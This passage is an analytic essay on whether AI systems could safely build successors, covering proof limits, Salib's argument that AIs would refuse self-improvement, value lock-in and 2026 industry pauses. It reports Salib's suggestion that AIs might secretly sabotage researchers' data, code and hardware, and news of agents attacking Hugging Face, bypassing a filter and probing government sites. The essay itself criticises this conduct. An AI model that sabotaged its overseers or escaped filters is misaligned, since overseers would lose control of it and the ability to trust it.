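Even a system that could prove facts about its successor would need a precise claim to prove. "The successor is better" is too vague, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* notes that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds similar limits for a checker that compares a system with its proposed replacement. Such results typically rely on awkward programs, such as one that predicts the checker's verdict and then does the opposite. Developers could reject any program they couldn't analyse, but that would rule out today's neural networks.

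A narrower claim is easier to prove, but the proof may not be very useful. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change brings an immediate benefit. The change can still destroy the conditions the agent needs to learn reliably. For example, a hospital's system might use 100 past cases to predict which patients will respond to a drug. A more flexible version could memorise all 100 cases. It would be easy to prove that this version scores perfectly on them, but it could do no better than chance on new patients.

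*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a related kind of drift, in which a system's true performance can fall because its proxy objective differs from what people want, even if the system never alters its goals. Checking that a successor has inherited the right goals would not catch this drift.

### Whether the system would refuse

A system that understood these difficulties might choose not to build a successor. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if people should fear a more capable system with different goals, so should an AI. He uses "fear" as a metaphor, meaning only that the AI would act as if it were afraid. His argument opposes that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI that can improve itself to do so because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

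Salib imagines a system trained to make paper clips. If it gives its successor a copy of its own objective, which rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for metal, and the successor is the stronger one. They could share a single reward instead, but the first system may have learned in training to value bending metal for its own sake, because bending earned it rewards. The successor might find that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the first system would regard this as a waste of metal. To pass on its real goals, the first system would have to find them among the billions of numbers that make up its network, which people can't do either.

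Salib argues that whether an AI refuses to build its successor depends on which ability it gains first: recognising the danger, improving itself or aligning the result. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since far more people can follow the plot of a *Terminator* film than can improve on the best AI. Alignment is probably hardest, because only a small share of the ways to build a capable system seem to produce an aligned one. If he is right, an AI with roughly human abilities would see the danger and stop until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at about the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than he expects, people would probably solve it soon too.

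Some goals may be easier to pass on than Salib supposes. A system that wanted as many paper clips as possible, whoever made them, could state its goal in a sentence and judge its successor by counting paper clips. A system that cared about consent, fairness and the wishes of patients would find the job much harder. The fear of building a successor with the wrong goals would then do most to restrain the systems with the best values. Salib answers that training has to reward a system for what it does itself, so a goal about everybody's paper clips is unlikely to arise. That may be true of paper clips, but other simple goals might not refer to the system that holds them.

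Many improvements don't obviously affect goals. In an online discussion of a shorter version of the paper, commenters suggest faster processors, better knowledge of the world, narrow AI tools and temporary copies that the system deletes after each task. A system could also change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib accepts that some of these changes are less risky, but expects them to bring smaller gains. He adds that a backup might be useless, because a version whose goals had changed would want to keep its new ones. This is a good reason to have someone other than the new version control the backup.

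Developers can also order a system to do the work and retrain it if it refuses. Salib reported that GPT-4 could explain the danger clearly. More capable systems have since done a growing share of the research that goes into their successors, which is some evidence against his prediction that AI systems would avoid such work. It doesn't refute the prediction, because he allowed that people might push ahead regardless, and present systems may have few lasting goals to protect.

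A system that resisted building its successor might cause worse problems. Salib suggests that AIs could prevent people from building superintelligence by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He thinks this might protect people from a danger they would otherwise create. But a company whose system was secretly sabotaging its research would already have lost control of that system. The company would be far better off with a system that openly told the director it couldn't make a successor safe.

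Salib's argument is also weakest for the systems that supporters of a handover want to use. A corrigible system that wants only what its director wants has no separate goals that a successor could abandon. Salib notes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system that fully shared its priorities.

### Values that nobody can change

If each system did pass on its values perfectly, people might be unable to correct a mistake in them. Patell and Guest (2026) encounter this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very capable AI to destroy them. The United States might build systems that refuse to help with such an attack, but those systems might still help build a successor that wouldn't refuse.

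A possible solution is for each system to pass a guarantee on to the next. A system would help build another only if the new one kept the guarantee and would demand the same of its own successor. If the first system followed this rule and the method never failed, every later system would follow it too.

Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult. Developers can't yet make even a single system refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can often remove its refusals easily. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without the guarantee.

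The method would be dangerous even if it worked. It would deliberately suppress people's ability to change a system's goals, an ability many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for locking in respect for other countries' sovereignty could lock in malicious principles just as well.

Even a decent principle can do harm if nobody can revise it. A principle of respecting sovereignty would stop a superintelligence from helping one country conquer another, but it might also stop the system from getting food into a city that a government was starving. If a province declared independence, the system would have to decide whose sovereignty to respect, perhaps using a definition that its designers wrote a century earlier.

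One remedy is to give the guarantee an expiry date. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up or the balance of power otherwise changes, so a ten-year promise might be enough. Developers could also make a procedure permanent instead of a value. For instance, every successor might have to accept any correction that both countries' legislatures approved. People could then correct their mistakes, but anyone who gained control of the procedure would control every later system.

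It is hard to stop an AI's values from drifting as each system builds the next while also keeping mistakes in those values fixable. A method that preserved good values for 20 generations would preserve bad ones equally well, and making values easy to correct also makes them easy to corrupt. Supporters of corrigibility hope to pass on only a willingness to accept correction. That seems the best compromise available, but it makes the people doing the correcting even more important, because their mistakes would spread to every successor.

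### Pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies paused some work in 2026, mostly because agents had broken rules rather than because of theorems about successors. But in February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer stop if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

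In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for countries to cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

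Later that month, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause did not hold up new models for long. By November, reviewers were testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

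A pause makes successors safer only if people use the time well. If they used it to cut the risk in each generation from 5% to 1%, the chance of getting through 20 generations would rise from 36% to 82%, but two weeks is probably far too short for that. A company that stops alone could make things worse. If it would have kept the risk at 1%, and a careless rival builds the next 20 generations at 5% instead, the chance of getting through them all falls from 82% to 36%.

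President Trump opposes slowing down AI development. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". But he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to hold talks on AI. Zuckerberg also opposes a coordinated slowdown, but the competition and lawsuits he relies on may not be enough, because competition rewards whoever finishes first and a lawsuit comes too late if a successor has gone irreversibly wrong.

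In November, Wang warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, and that Hinton had recently said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence, create a cabinet-level agency, and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place.

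Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international halt with China. Opponents often say China would carry on. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, answers that China is worried about the danger too and that it is too early to give up on an agreement. September's talks lend his view some support, but the two governments have agreed only to talk, which is much easier than letting each other inspect their data centres.

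The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, another critic of the industry, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control AI. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody was about to build, and governments could still use existing systems to watch their citizens.
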